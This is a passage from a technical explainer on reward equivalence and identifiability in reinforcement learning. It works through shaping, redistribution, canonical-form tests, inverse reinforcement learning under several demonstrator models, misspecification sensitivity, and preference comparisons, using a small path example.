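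The method did well where the estimates were good. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it completed 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks of a familiar kind and 75.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 92.8% and 71.5% for the strongest competitor. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks it did slightly worse than the competitor, completing 88.7% against 90.2%. The potential worked best as a supplement to the other part of the score. Used alone, it reached only 80.3% on the familiar tasks. Zheng and colleagues also reduce the potential's weight as the success rate on a task rises. Without this adjustment, the result on familiar tasks dropped to 87.6%, below the 89.7% that the other part of the score achieved alone.

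## Testing whether two rewards agree in a known environment

An engineer who doesn't know the transition law can safely add only potential shaping to a reward. Knowing the law allows other safe changes, and also makes it possible to calculate whether any two reward functions agree. This is useful when someone has simplified a reward by hand, or when two learned rewards look different but may still agree.

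### What a fixed transition law makes harmless

Suppose an action leads to two states with probability one half each. One reward function pays 1 in both cases, while another pays 3 in the first and −1 in the second. Both pay 1 on average, so every policy has the same expected return under either. This is an example of successor redistribution, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define (as "S'-redistribution") as any change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ that satisfies

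$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0$$

for every state and action. The return of a single run can still change, which would matter to somebody who cares about risk as well as the average.

An impossible transition has probability 0 and drops out of the sum, so its reward can take any value. On the path, the reward function has twelve entries for transitions out of A and B (two states, two actions and three next states). Each action has only one possible next state, so eight of these entries are for impossible transitions. The reward of 10 for walking from A and staying there, in the earlier example, was one of them.

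Redistribution leaves every action value unchanged. The converse also holds, because the definition of $Q^\pi$ can be rearranged to give the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s')] = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')].$$

The full table of action values for a known policy determines the average reward of every action in each state, but not how that reward varies with the next state.

The rewards for leaving an unreachable state are also free. A state is unreachable if no policy can bring the agent there from any starting state. Suppose a side street C joins the path at A, but no step leads into C and the agent never starts there. The rewards for leaving C then have no effect on any policy's overall value. They can still change which action is best in C, and therefore which policies are optimal under the strict definition, which covers every state. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023)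 point out in *STARC* that one can remove unreachable states, and the results below assume that all remaining states are reachable.

### When two rewards order policies the same way

Redistribution doesn't change any policy's value, so it preserves the policy ordering, as do shaping and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards order policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

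The proof starts by writing a policy's expected return as a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is again the reward averaged over next states. The weight $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its weights, and each reward gives a linear function of these points. If two linear functions order the points the same way, then $J_2 = cJ_1 + b$ for some positive $c$ and some $b$. The factor $c$ corresponds to scaling the reward by a positive constant, so we only need to find the reward changes that add the same constant to every policy's value.

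Skalse and Abate count dimensions to find the changes to the average rewards that shift the value of every policy equally. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, there are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ average rewards. The policies fill a region with $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions, one for each action probability that can be chosen freely. This leaves $|\mathcal{S}|$ independent changes that shift all policies equally. Potential shaping supplies $|\mathcal{S}|$ independent changes, one for the potential of each state, so it accounts for all of them.

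Leaving aside G, where the agent has no choices, the path has four average rewards and two potentials. Shaping reduces the four rewards to two numbers, and scaling removes their common size. The policy ordering therefore depends only on the signs of these two numbers and their ratio.

The ordering itself can depend on where the agent starts. An agent that tosses a coin in A and always walks in B earns 0.82 when it starts in A. An agent that always walks in A but turns back in B one time in four earns 0.85 from the same start. When both start in B, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.94, so their order reverses. However, two rewards that give the same ordering for one starting distribution give the same ordering for all of them, as Skalse and Abate note in their 2024 paper.

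### Testing the ordering with advantages

To test whether two rewards order policies the same way, we can choose any policy $\pi$, compute its advantage function $A^\pi(s,a)$ under both rewards, and check whether one advantage function is a positive multiple of the other over all reachable states and actions. If so, the rewards agree, and otherwise they don't. This avoids searching through all combinations of shaping, redistribution and scaling.

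This works because the advantage function is a canonical form, a representative chosen by a fixed rule from each class of rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues construct one as follows:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr].$$

This transformation is called value-adjusted levelling. The terms with $V^\pi$ are potential shaping, with the policy's own value function as the potential. Taking the expectation over the next state is redistribution, since it gives every next state the average reward. The result therefore belongs to the same class as $R$. It also equals $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the advantage.

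If two rewards have the same advantage function, shaping and redistribution can turn each reward into that function, and so into the other reward. Conversely, redistribution does not change $Q^\pi$ or $V^\pi$, and shaping lowers both by $\Phi(s)$, so neither changes the advantage. Scaling the reward scales the advantage by the same factor, so the test is whether one advantage function is a positive multiple of the other, not whether the two are equal.

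The policy $\pi$ that always walks is optimal under the earlier shaped path reward, with $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.5$, so its action values are the ones already calculated for that reward. Waiting has an advantage of $0.81 - 0.90 = -0.09$, and going back has an advantage of $0.31 - 0.50 = -0.19$. Both advantages are the same as under the original reward.

Another choice of policy gives different numbers but the same conclusion. For an agent that always waits in A and turns back in B, the advantage of walking is 0 in A and 1 in B under both rewards. The policy can be a bad one, but it must be the same for both rewards. The only exception is that the test also works with each reward's optimal advantage function, even when the two rewards have different optimal policies.

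Another canonical form is the member of each class with the smallest sum of squared rewards, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove to be unique. They use canonical forms to build distances between rewards, but any canonical form will do for a yes-or-no test. But the one that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020 removes only shaping, not redistribution, because they wanted it to be independent of the transition law, so it would treat the rewards (1, 1) and (3, −1) as different.

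### When two rewards have the same optimal policies

For a reward that will only be used to find an optimal policy, the full ordering is more than necessary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show exactly which changes are then allowed. They call $R_2$ an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\bigr] \leq \Psi(s)$$

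for all states and actions, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. Two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they are related in this way.

$\Psi$ is the optimal value function of $R_2$. In each state, the left-hand side equals $\Psi(s)$ for at least one action and exceeds it for none, so $\Psi(s)$ is the maximum of the left-hand side over actions. This equation defines the optimal value function and has only one solution. The actions that reach the maximum are the optimal actions under $R_2$, and the condition makes them the same as those under $R_1$.

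We can also use the inequality to build such rewards. $\Psi$ can take any values, except that it must be 0 in terminal states. Each optimal action must have an average reward of exactly $\Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$, and every other action can have any average reward less than this.

On the path, let $\Psi(\text{A}) = 5$, $\Psi(\text{B}) = 2$ and $\Psi(\text{G}) = 0$. The reward must then be $5 - 0.9 \times 2 = 3.2$ for walking from A and 2 for walking from B. It must be less than $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ for waiting in A, and less than $2 - 0.9 \times 5 = -2.5$ for going back from B. Rewards of 0.4 for waiting and −3 for going back satisfy these limits, so the best policy is still to walk from both A and B.

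The two inferior actions now have advantages of −0.1 and −0.5, compared with −0.09 and −0.19 originally. The second was about twice as large as the first and is now five times as large, so the new reward must order some policies differently. For example, of the two agents compared earlier, both starting in A, the one that tosses a coin there originally earned less than the one that turns back in B one time in four (0.82 against 0.85). Under the new reward it earns more (4.91 against 4.86), because turning back is now worse relative to the inferior action in A.

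We can test whether two given rewards have the same optimal policies without searching for $\Psi$. The direct method is to solve both tasks and check that the optimal actions are the same in every reachable state. Another method is to solve only the task with reward $R_1$ and compute the advantage function of an optimal policy under $R_2$. The rewards pass if the advantage is 0 for exactly the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and negative for all others, because the policy's value under $R_2$ then satisfies the condition on $\Psi$.

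One advantage function is therefore enough to answer both questions. The table shows the results of the two tests for several edits of the path reward, using the policy that always walks. That policy's own actions always have advantage 0, so only the other two actions matter.

| Reward | Advantage of waiting in A | Advantage of going back from B | Same ordering? | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
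| Original | −0.09 | −0.19 | | |
| Shaped, $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.5$ | −0.09 | −0.19 | yes | yes |
| Doubled | −0.18 | −0.38 | yes | yes |
| Penalty of 1 for each wait | −1.09 | −0.19 | no | yes |
| Bonus of 0.1 for reaching B | −0.10 | −0.10 | no | yes |
| Bonus of 0.5 for reaching B | −0.14 | +0.26 | no | no |
| Built from $\Psi$ | −0.10 | −0.50 | no | yes |

Sharing optimal policies is a much coarser relation than sharing an ordering of policies. On the path, the optimal actions can combine in nine ways, since in each of A and B either action can be better or the two can tie. Even when walking is best in both states, there are infinitely many orderings, because the ratio between the two advantages can be any positive number.

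The optimal actions determine how a reward orders policies only when at most one action in the whole environment is inferior. There is then at most one nonzero optimal advantage, and scaling the reward can give it any size. If waiting tied with walking in A, going back from B would be the only inferior action, and all rewards with these optimal actions would order policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that every environment with more than one state or more than two actions allows rewards that have the same optimal policies but order policies differently.

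### How the classes fit together

Each class of changes contains the previous one and preserves less. Redistribution preserves all action values. Also allowing shaping preserves only the advantages, and allowing positive scaling as well preserves them only up to a common factor. The optimality-preserving transformations preserve only which actions are optimal.

| Allowed changes | What they preserve | What is left if the reward is $r(s,a)$ |
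|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | every action value | no change at all |
| Redistribution and shaping | every advantage | adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ |
| Redistribution, shaping and scaling | the policy ordering | the same, and positive scaling |
| Optimality-preserving transformations | the optimal actions in every state | the same inequality, with $r_2(s,a)$ as the reward |

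Redistribution includes arbitrarily changing the rewards on impossible transitions, so this change belongs in every row of the table. Arbitrarily changing the rewards on transitions out of unreachable states doesn't fit into the table, because it preserves the policy ordering but can change which actions are optimal in those states.

The last column covers rewards that cannot depend on the next state. Redistribution disappears because there is nothing to redistribute, but shaping remains. Skalse and Abate (2023) warn against restricting the two classes separately, which would leave only constant potentials. Shaping followed by redistribution can replace the shaping term with its average, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$, which depends only on the state and action, so every potential is still available. For example, suppose walking from A on a slippery path succeeds half the time.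 Shaping with $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.5$ adds 0.45 for arriving in B and nothing for slipping, while the version that depends only on state and action adds 0.225 for each attempt.

All of these classes except positive scaling depend on the transition law, the discount or both. A positive result from either test therefore holds only for the environment used in the test, and redistribution in particular can do great harm once the transition law changes.

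### Where the tests become difficult

The test of optimal policies has to compare the two rewards' full sets of optimal actions. Training on each reward and comparing the results can give the wrong answer, because a reinforcement learning program usually returns only one optimal policy, even when several are tied. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one that always walks. If a program trained on it returned that policy, the zero reward would look equivalent to the path reward. A single policy shows all the optimal actions only if it gives each of them some probability.

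The sets can also change abruptly. If the reward for waiting in A were 0.09, waiting would tie with walking. At 0.089 walking is better, and at 0.091 waiting forever is better, so these two rewards fail the test. Yet if the true reward for waiting is 0.089, an agent that waits forever earns 0.89 instead of 0.90. The test detects the disagreement but doesn't measure how much an agent would lose by optimizing the wrong reward.

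Both tests are sensitive to errors in estimated values, because an advantage is often a small difference between two much larger values. On the path, an error of 0.05 in the value of B changes the estimated advantage of walking from A by 0.045, which is half the true gap between walking and waiting. Two equivalent rewards will almost never produce exactly proportional estimates, so the tester has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

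Skalse, Motwani and colleagues encountered this in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. They compared its reward with a randomly shaped copy and with three rewards that were not equivalent to it. They estimated the canonical forms from samples, rescaled each to length 1 and measured how far each was from the original reward's. Equivalent rewards should be 0 apart and opposite rewards 2 apart. The estimated distances were 0.90 for the shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the original with its sign reversed.

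The order is right, but the distance that should have been 0 is far from 0. They suggest this is because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical forms would explain both errors, because it makes equivalent rewards look less alike and opposite rewards look less opposed. Including a shaped copy in any such comparison, as they did, helps because it shows what estimate to expect at that noise level when the true distance is 0.

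In large state spaces, nobody can check every state and action. Two rewards may agree on every sampled step but differ on one that the sampling policy rarely takes. A sensible choice is therefore a policy that tries every action, such as the uniformly random one in the Reacher experiment. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Value-adjusted levelling can be estimated in continuous environments from sampled transitions, without a formula for the transition law, but the proofs do not cover that case.

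In a large environment, checking that two rewards order all policies the same way can be easier than checking only that they have the same optimal policies. The ordering test requires only the value of one policy under each reward, and the tester can choose a policy that is easy to evaluate. The test of optimal policies requires at least one policy that is truly optimal, which learning algorithms for large problems usually cannot guarantee. Rewards that pass the ordering test also have the same optimal policies, but rewards that fail it may or may not.

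## Finding what demonstrations leave undetermined

The tests above compare two given rewards. A learner who has only demonstrations has to find every reward that fits them. Lazzati and Metelli call this set the feasible set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). Its size depends on the rule the demonstrator uses to turn a reward into behaviour. Suppose at first that the learner knows this rule, the environment and the demonstrator's exact policy.

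### Optimal demonstrators

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their best-known result is for rewards $r(s)$ that depend only on the state. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, $P_a$ the matrix for taking some other action $a$ everywhere, and $r$ the list of rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the policy is optimal exactly when every entry of

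$$(P - P_a)(I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

is at least 0, for every other action $a$.

The product $(I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$ is the demonstrator's value function. Each entry therefore compares the expected value of the next state under the demonstrated action with its expected value under the alternative. The reward for the current state is the same under both actions, so it cancels.

On the path, a demonstrator who always walks has $V(\text{B}) = r(\text{B})$ and $V(\text{A}) = r(\text{A}) + 0.9\,r(\text{B})$, and G is worth 0. Walking from A is optimal if B is worth at least as much as A, and walking from B is optimal if G is. These conditions become

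$$r(\text{A}) \leq 0.1\,r(\text{B}), \qquad r(\text{A}) \leq -0.9\,r(\text{B}).$$

A reward of −1 in both A and B satisfies these conditions, as if the agent wanted to get off the path. So does a reward of −1 in A and 1 in B, since the reward in B isn't enough to justify going back through A. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies them.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly favours the demonstrated actions over the next best ones, with a limit on the size of the rewards and a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of their absolute values. With a limit of 1 and no penalty, this gives −1 in both A and B. This reward happens to order all policies correctly: its advantages for waiting and going back are −0.81 and −1.71, nine times those of the original reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the method gives −1 in A and 0 in B, both advantages are −0.9, and the ordering is wrong. Both rewards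 fit the demonstrations, so $\lambda$ cannot be chosen from the demonstrations alone.

For rewards that may depend on the whole step, what demonstrations leave undetermined depends on how much of the optimal behaviour the learner sees. Suppose the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action the learner never sees must be suboptimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that the data then identify the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. In the path example, the learner knows that waiting and going back have negative advantages, but not their size. The zero reward no longer fits, because it would make waiting optimal too.

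A demonstrator who picks only one of several tied actions provides less information. The learner can't tell whether an action that was never shown is worse or tied, so the zero reward fits again, and an agent trained on it might wait in A forever. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that an optimal demonstrator guarantees a learned reward with the right optimal policies only if it shows all the optimal actions. Even then, the demonstrations usually don't determine the ordering of all policies.

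Recordings leave more undetermined, because they cover only the states the demonstrator visits. If every recording starts in B and goes straight to G, the learner has no evidence about which action is best in A. The recordings still constrain the rewards in A somewhat, because those rewards affect the value of going back from B to A. If each wait in A gave a reward of 1, being in A would be worth 10. The reward for going back from B would then have to be less than $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$, or the demonstrator would have gone back.

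### Entropy-regularised demonstrators

An entropy-regularised demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and the probabilities contain information about the rewards. Write $V(s)$ for the soft value of a state, $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$. The demonstrator's policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp((Q_\alpha(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms and replacing $Q_\alpha$ by its definition gives

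$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The learner knows the policy but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function $V$ gives a reward that explains the policy, and that there are no other explanations. To see why any $V$ works, put this reward back into the definition of the soft value:

$$\alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\alpha}\right) = V(s) + \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s).$$

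So $V$ satisfies the equation for the soft value function. This equation has only one solution, because the largest difference between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times itself, and so must be 0. The chosen $V$ is therefore the soft value function for this reward, and $\pi$ is the policy that goes with it.

Suppose a demonstrator on the path has temperature 1 and walks with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. The episode ends at G, with $V(\text{G}) = 0$. The table gives the rewards for two choices of $V$.

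| Step | Probability | Reward with $V = 0$ | Reward with $V(\text{B}) = 2$, $V(\text{A}) = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, walk | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| A, wait | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| B, walk | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.89 |
| B, back | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 |

Walking from A is the better immediate choice in one column and the worse one in the other, yet both columns produce the same behaviour because they differ by potential shaping with $\Phi(\text{B}) = -2$. The policy determines only two independent numbers for the four rewards, so both potentials are left undetermined.

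This freedom is harmless if the environment stays the same. Under both rewards, the optimal advantages are −1.58 for waiting and −2.48 for going back, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that, for rewards $R(s,a,s')$, the policy of an entropy-regularised demonstrator identifies the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Recordings of this demonstrator are almost as informative as its policy, because it eventually tries every action in every reachable state.

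Choosing $V = 0$ makes the reward equal to $\alpha \log \pi$, so the demonstrator appears to care only about the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues find that this choice is implicit in an older form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Using this method amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted, which the observed behaviour cannot disprove.

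However, zero reward no longer explains every demonstration. With zero reward on the path, the agent would collect only the bonus for randomness, which stops at G, so it would go back from B more than half the time. The demonstrator above goes back only 10% of the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises the habit of using constant rewards to argue that every such problem is hopeless.

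A deadline can also remove the remaining freedom. Suppose the demonstrator stops after a fixed number of steps and gains nothing afterwards. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so in A an agent with the first reward in the table walks 80% of the time, while an agent with the second walks 40% of the time. One step earlier, the choices also reflect how much each state is worth with one step left. Cao and colleagues prove that such data can identify the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the payoff at the end. If each action always has the same result in a given state and the agent can stay put in its starting state, a deadline one step longer than the agent needs to reach the farthest state is enough, which is three steps on the path.

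### Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and the value of mistakes

The learner can read a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's optimal advantages off the action probabilities, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0:

$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the probabilities in the table, the advantage is −1.39 for waiting and −2.20 for going back. The rewards $r(s,a)$ that fit the demonstrations are those of the form $A^*(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V$ can be any function of the state. The demonstrations again leave the reward undetermined up to shaping, and also up to redistribution if the reward may depend on the next state.

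The two models leave the same kind of ambiguity but lead to different inferred rewards. The difference is small in this example, where going back is 1.58 times as bad as waiting under one model and 1.57 times as bad under the other, but it can be much larger. An entropy-regularised agent with the original path reward and temperature 1 walks from B only about 3% of the time, because reaching G ends its entropy bonuses. A learner who assumed this agent was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that going back is the best action in B.

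A noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one because the frequency of a mistake shows how large a loss it causes. A perfect demonstrator never waits in A, whether the loss from waiting is 0.01 or 100. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ waits almost half the time if the loss is 0.01 and almost never if it is 100. The learner needs to know $\beta$ to find the absolute size of the losses, but not to compare them.

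This advantage depends on having enough data, and the most informative actions can be very rare. With the original path reward and $\beta = 100$, the demonstrator goes back about once in 180 million visits to B. If the recordings never show it going back, the estimated probability is 0 and the formula gives an estimated advantage of minus infinity. In practice, a demonstrator who makes mistakes this rarely reveals little more than an optimal one.

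Systematic errors can be informative too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with two rewards in different directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but an observer can infer which reward is larger only by knowing that the person is optimistic.

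### When the planning method is also unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how the person plans. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly. For simplicity, the policy picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

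For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward, and observing them in more environments may not help. Three explanations of a person who always walks along the path show how poorly behaviour can match reward.

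| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and walks | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for walking, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for walking, 0 otherwise |

Under the second pair, a program that optimised its reward with foresight would never reach G. It would move back and forth between A and B, collecting 1 on every other step.

The possible losses are large. The worst policy under a reward $R$ is the best one under $-R$, so any policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies under $R$. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that gap or more, and this bound is strongest when $R$ is chosen to make the gap as large as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from work by Everitt and colleagues. On the path, starting in A, the largest possible gap is 20. It occurs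 if each wait gives 1 and each walk from A or return from B gives −1, since waiting forever then earns 10 and shuttling forever earns −10. Whatever policy an assistant chooses, there is a reward it can't exclude under which it loses at least 10.

Preferring simple explanations does not determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, which makes those pairs at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also takes very little code, so a preference for simplicity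 cannot distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite. The proofs require a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

They also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones, so simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The sensible explanation has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Observers also disagree about which behaviour is rational. This argument about length is a conjecture and may be wrong. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour works by computing what they want and how they plan, the sensible explanation is about as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't favour the sensible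 explanation, and the result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so humans must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with data, would be enough. On the path, it is enough to assume that a person usually takes the action that is best in the long run and takes inferior actions less often, which excludes all three pairs in the table.

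In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, which seems more attractive than assuming it. They learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how people act, so it matters which errors in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) show exactly when an error is harmless. Two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, if the application requires it, the same policy ordering. Suppose the learner assumes a model $f$ that determines the reward up to this equivalence, but the demonstrator follows $g$. The learned reward is guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one if and only if, for every reward $R$, $g$ behaves as $f$ would under some reward equivalent to $R$. This rules out any $g$ that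 produces behaviour impossible under $f$.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, showing all optimal actions | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and exactly the optimal ones most often | a wrong $\beta$ |
| Entropy-regularised | any, if the demonstrator acts as the model would under a reward with the same optimal policies | a wrong $\alpha$ |

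As the second row shows, a learner who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Recovering the correct ordering of all policies requires more. A wrong temperature is harmless because it scales all the inferred advantages by the same positive factor. But if the demonstrator is careful in B and careless in A, no single factor corrects the error, and the learned reward may misjudge how bad waiting is compared with going back.

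These results don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a very wrong one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the error with a distance that is 0 if two rewards order policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. For the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised models, the learned reward is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if the demonstrator's behaviour always matches the model's prediction for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

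They also calculate how far that other reward may be from the true one. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, it may differ by a change of size at most

$$\lVert c(R) \rVert \cdot \sin\bigl(2\arcsin(\varepsilon/2)\bigr) \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert c(R) \rVert,$$

where $c(R)$ is the canonical form with the smallest sum of squares and size means the square root of that sum. (This formula fits a distance that runs from 0 to 2. For one that runs from 0 to 1, elementary geometry allows about twice as much.) The original path reward has size 1, but its canonical form has size only 0.17, because shaping can remove most of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula allows a change of just 0.017.

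Errors in the discount or the transition law are more troublesome. The 2024 paper proves that even a small error in either one can have a large effect on the learned reward. Skalse and Abate had proved in 2023 that such errors can lead to the wrong optimal policies, but had presumed that small errors would have small effects. If the learner's discount differs at all from the demonstrator's, and actions affect the next state somewhere in the environment, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the learned and true rewards. At a distance of 0.5, the canonical forms of the two rewards point 60 degrees apart. The same result holds for any error in the transition law, and both results apply to all three standard models. People's true discounts are hard to establish, since published estimates vary widely.

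In the path example, a small error in the assumed discount can have a large effect. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the original path reward and a discount of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. With $V(\text{B}) = 50$ and $V(\text{A}) = 0$, the reward $A^*(s,a) + V(s) - 0.89\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ fits the data perfectly under the learner's assumed discount. The correct formula would subtract $0.9 \times 50$ for reaching B, but the learner's subtracts only $0.89 \times 50$, which leaves a bonus of 0.5 for each arrival in B. In the earlier example, that bonus was enough to make the agent turn back every time.

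An error in the transition law has a similar effect. If the learner doesn't know the path is slippery, the data seem to place no limit on the reward for slipping, which caused the trouble in the earlier example. Even when rewards have the form $r(s,a)$, the wrong transition law distorts $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and a large $V$ magnifies the distortion.

These are worst cases over all the rewards a learner might return, and its choice of $V$ matters. With $V = 0$, the formulas for both noisy models use neither the discount nor the transition law, so errors in either have no effect. The resulting reward orders policies correctly in the demonstrator's environment. But setting $V = 0$ does not identify which part of an action's value comes from the immediate reward, so the resulting reward is not guaranteed to order policies correctly if the environment changes.

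Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that policy errors of up to $\delta$ lead to reward errors of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when any two rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. If the possible rewards include all those of some fixed size, no continuous model meets this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. Both noisy models are continuous, so this result applies to them.

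The problem arises when the demonstrator is almost indifferent. If the path reward is divided by 1,000 and $\beta = 10$, the demonstrator walks 50.02% of the time in A and 50.05% in B. If the reward for reaching G is negative instead, these become 50% and 49.75%. The two rewards order policies in opposite ways, but the probabilities differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a learner with a few thousand observations could easily confuse them. The demonstrator in the earlier table, who walks 80% and 90% of the time, is much easier to interpret, because estimating 79% instead of 80% in A would change the inferred advantage of waiting only from −1.39 to −1.32.

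*Human irrationality* tested reward inference with many models of bias from psychology. Skalse and Abate report that wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward in these tests, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

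## Finding what preference comparisons leave undetermined

When people compare stretches of behaviour instead of demonstrating it, the logistic model from the first section, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a labeller prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[g(\zeta_2) - g(\zeta_1)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With unlimited data the learner knows $p$ for every pair it asks about, and can solve for the returns:

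$$g(\zeta_2) - g(\zeta_1) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The 87% preference in the earlier example gives the correct difference of 0.19. If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, it can determine the reward differences only up to a common positive factor.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so a learner must either fix the level by convention or use the reward only to compare. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows the return to be any function of the whole episode, not just a sum of step rewards. The return is then identifiable up to an additive constant. The paper's guarantees are unaffected by this constant because they are stated in terms of predicted choice probabilities, which do not depend on it.

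What differences in return say about the rewards of single steps depends on which stretches people compare.

### Fragments and complete episodes

The most informative format allows comparisons between any two fragments of behaviour, including an empty one with return 0. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment reveals that step's reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition and leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. The comparisons even reveal potential shaping, because a fragment that stops in B keeps the discounted potential of B in its return.

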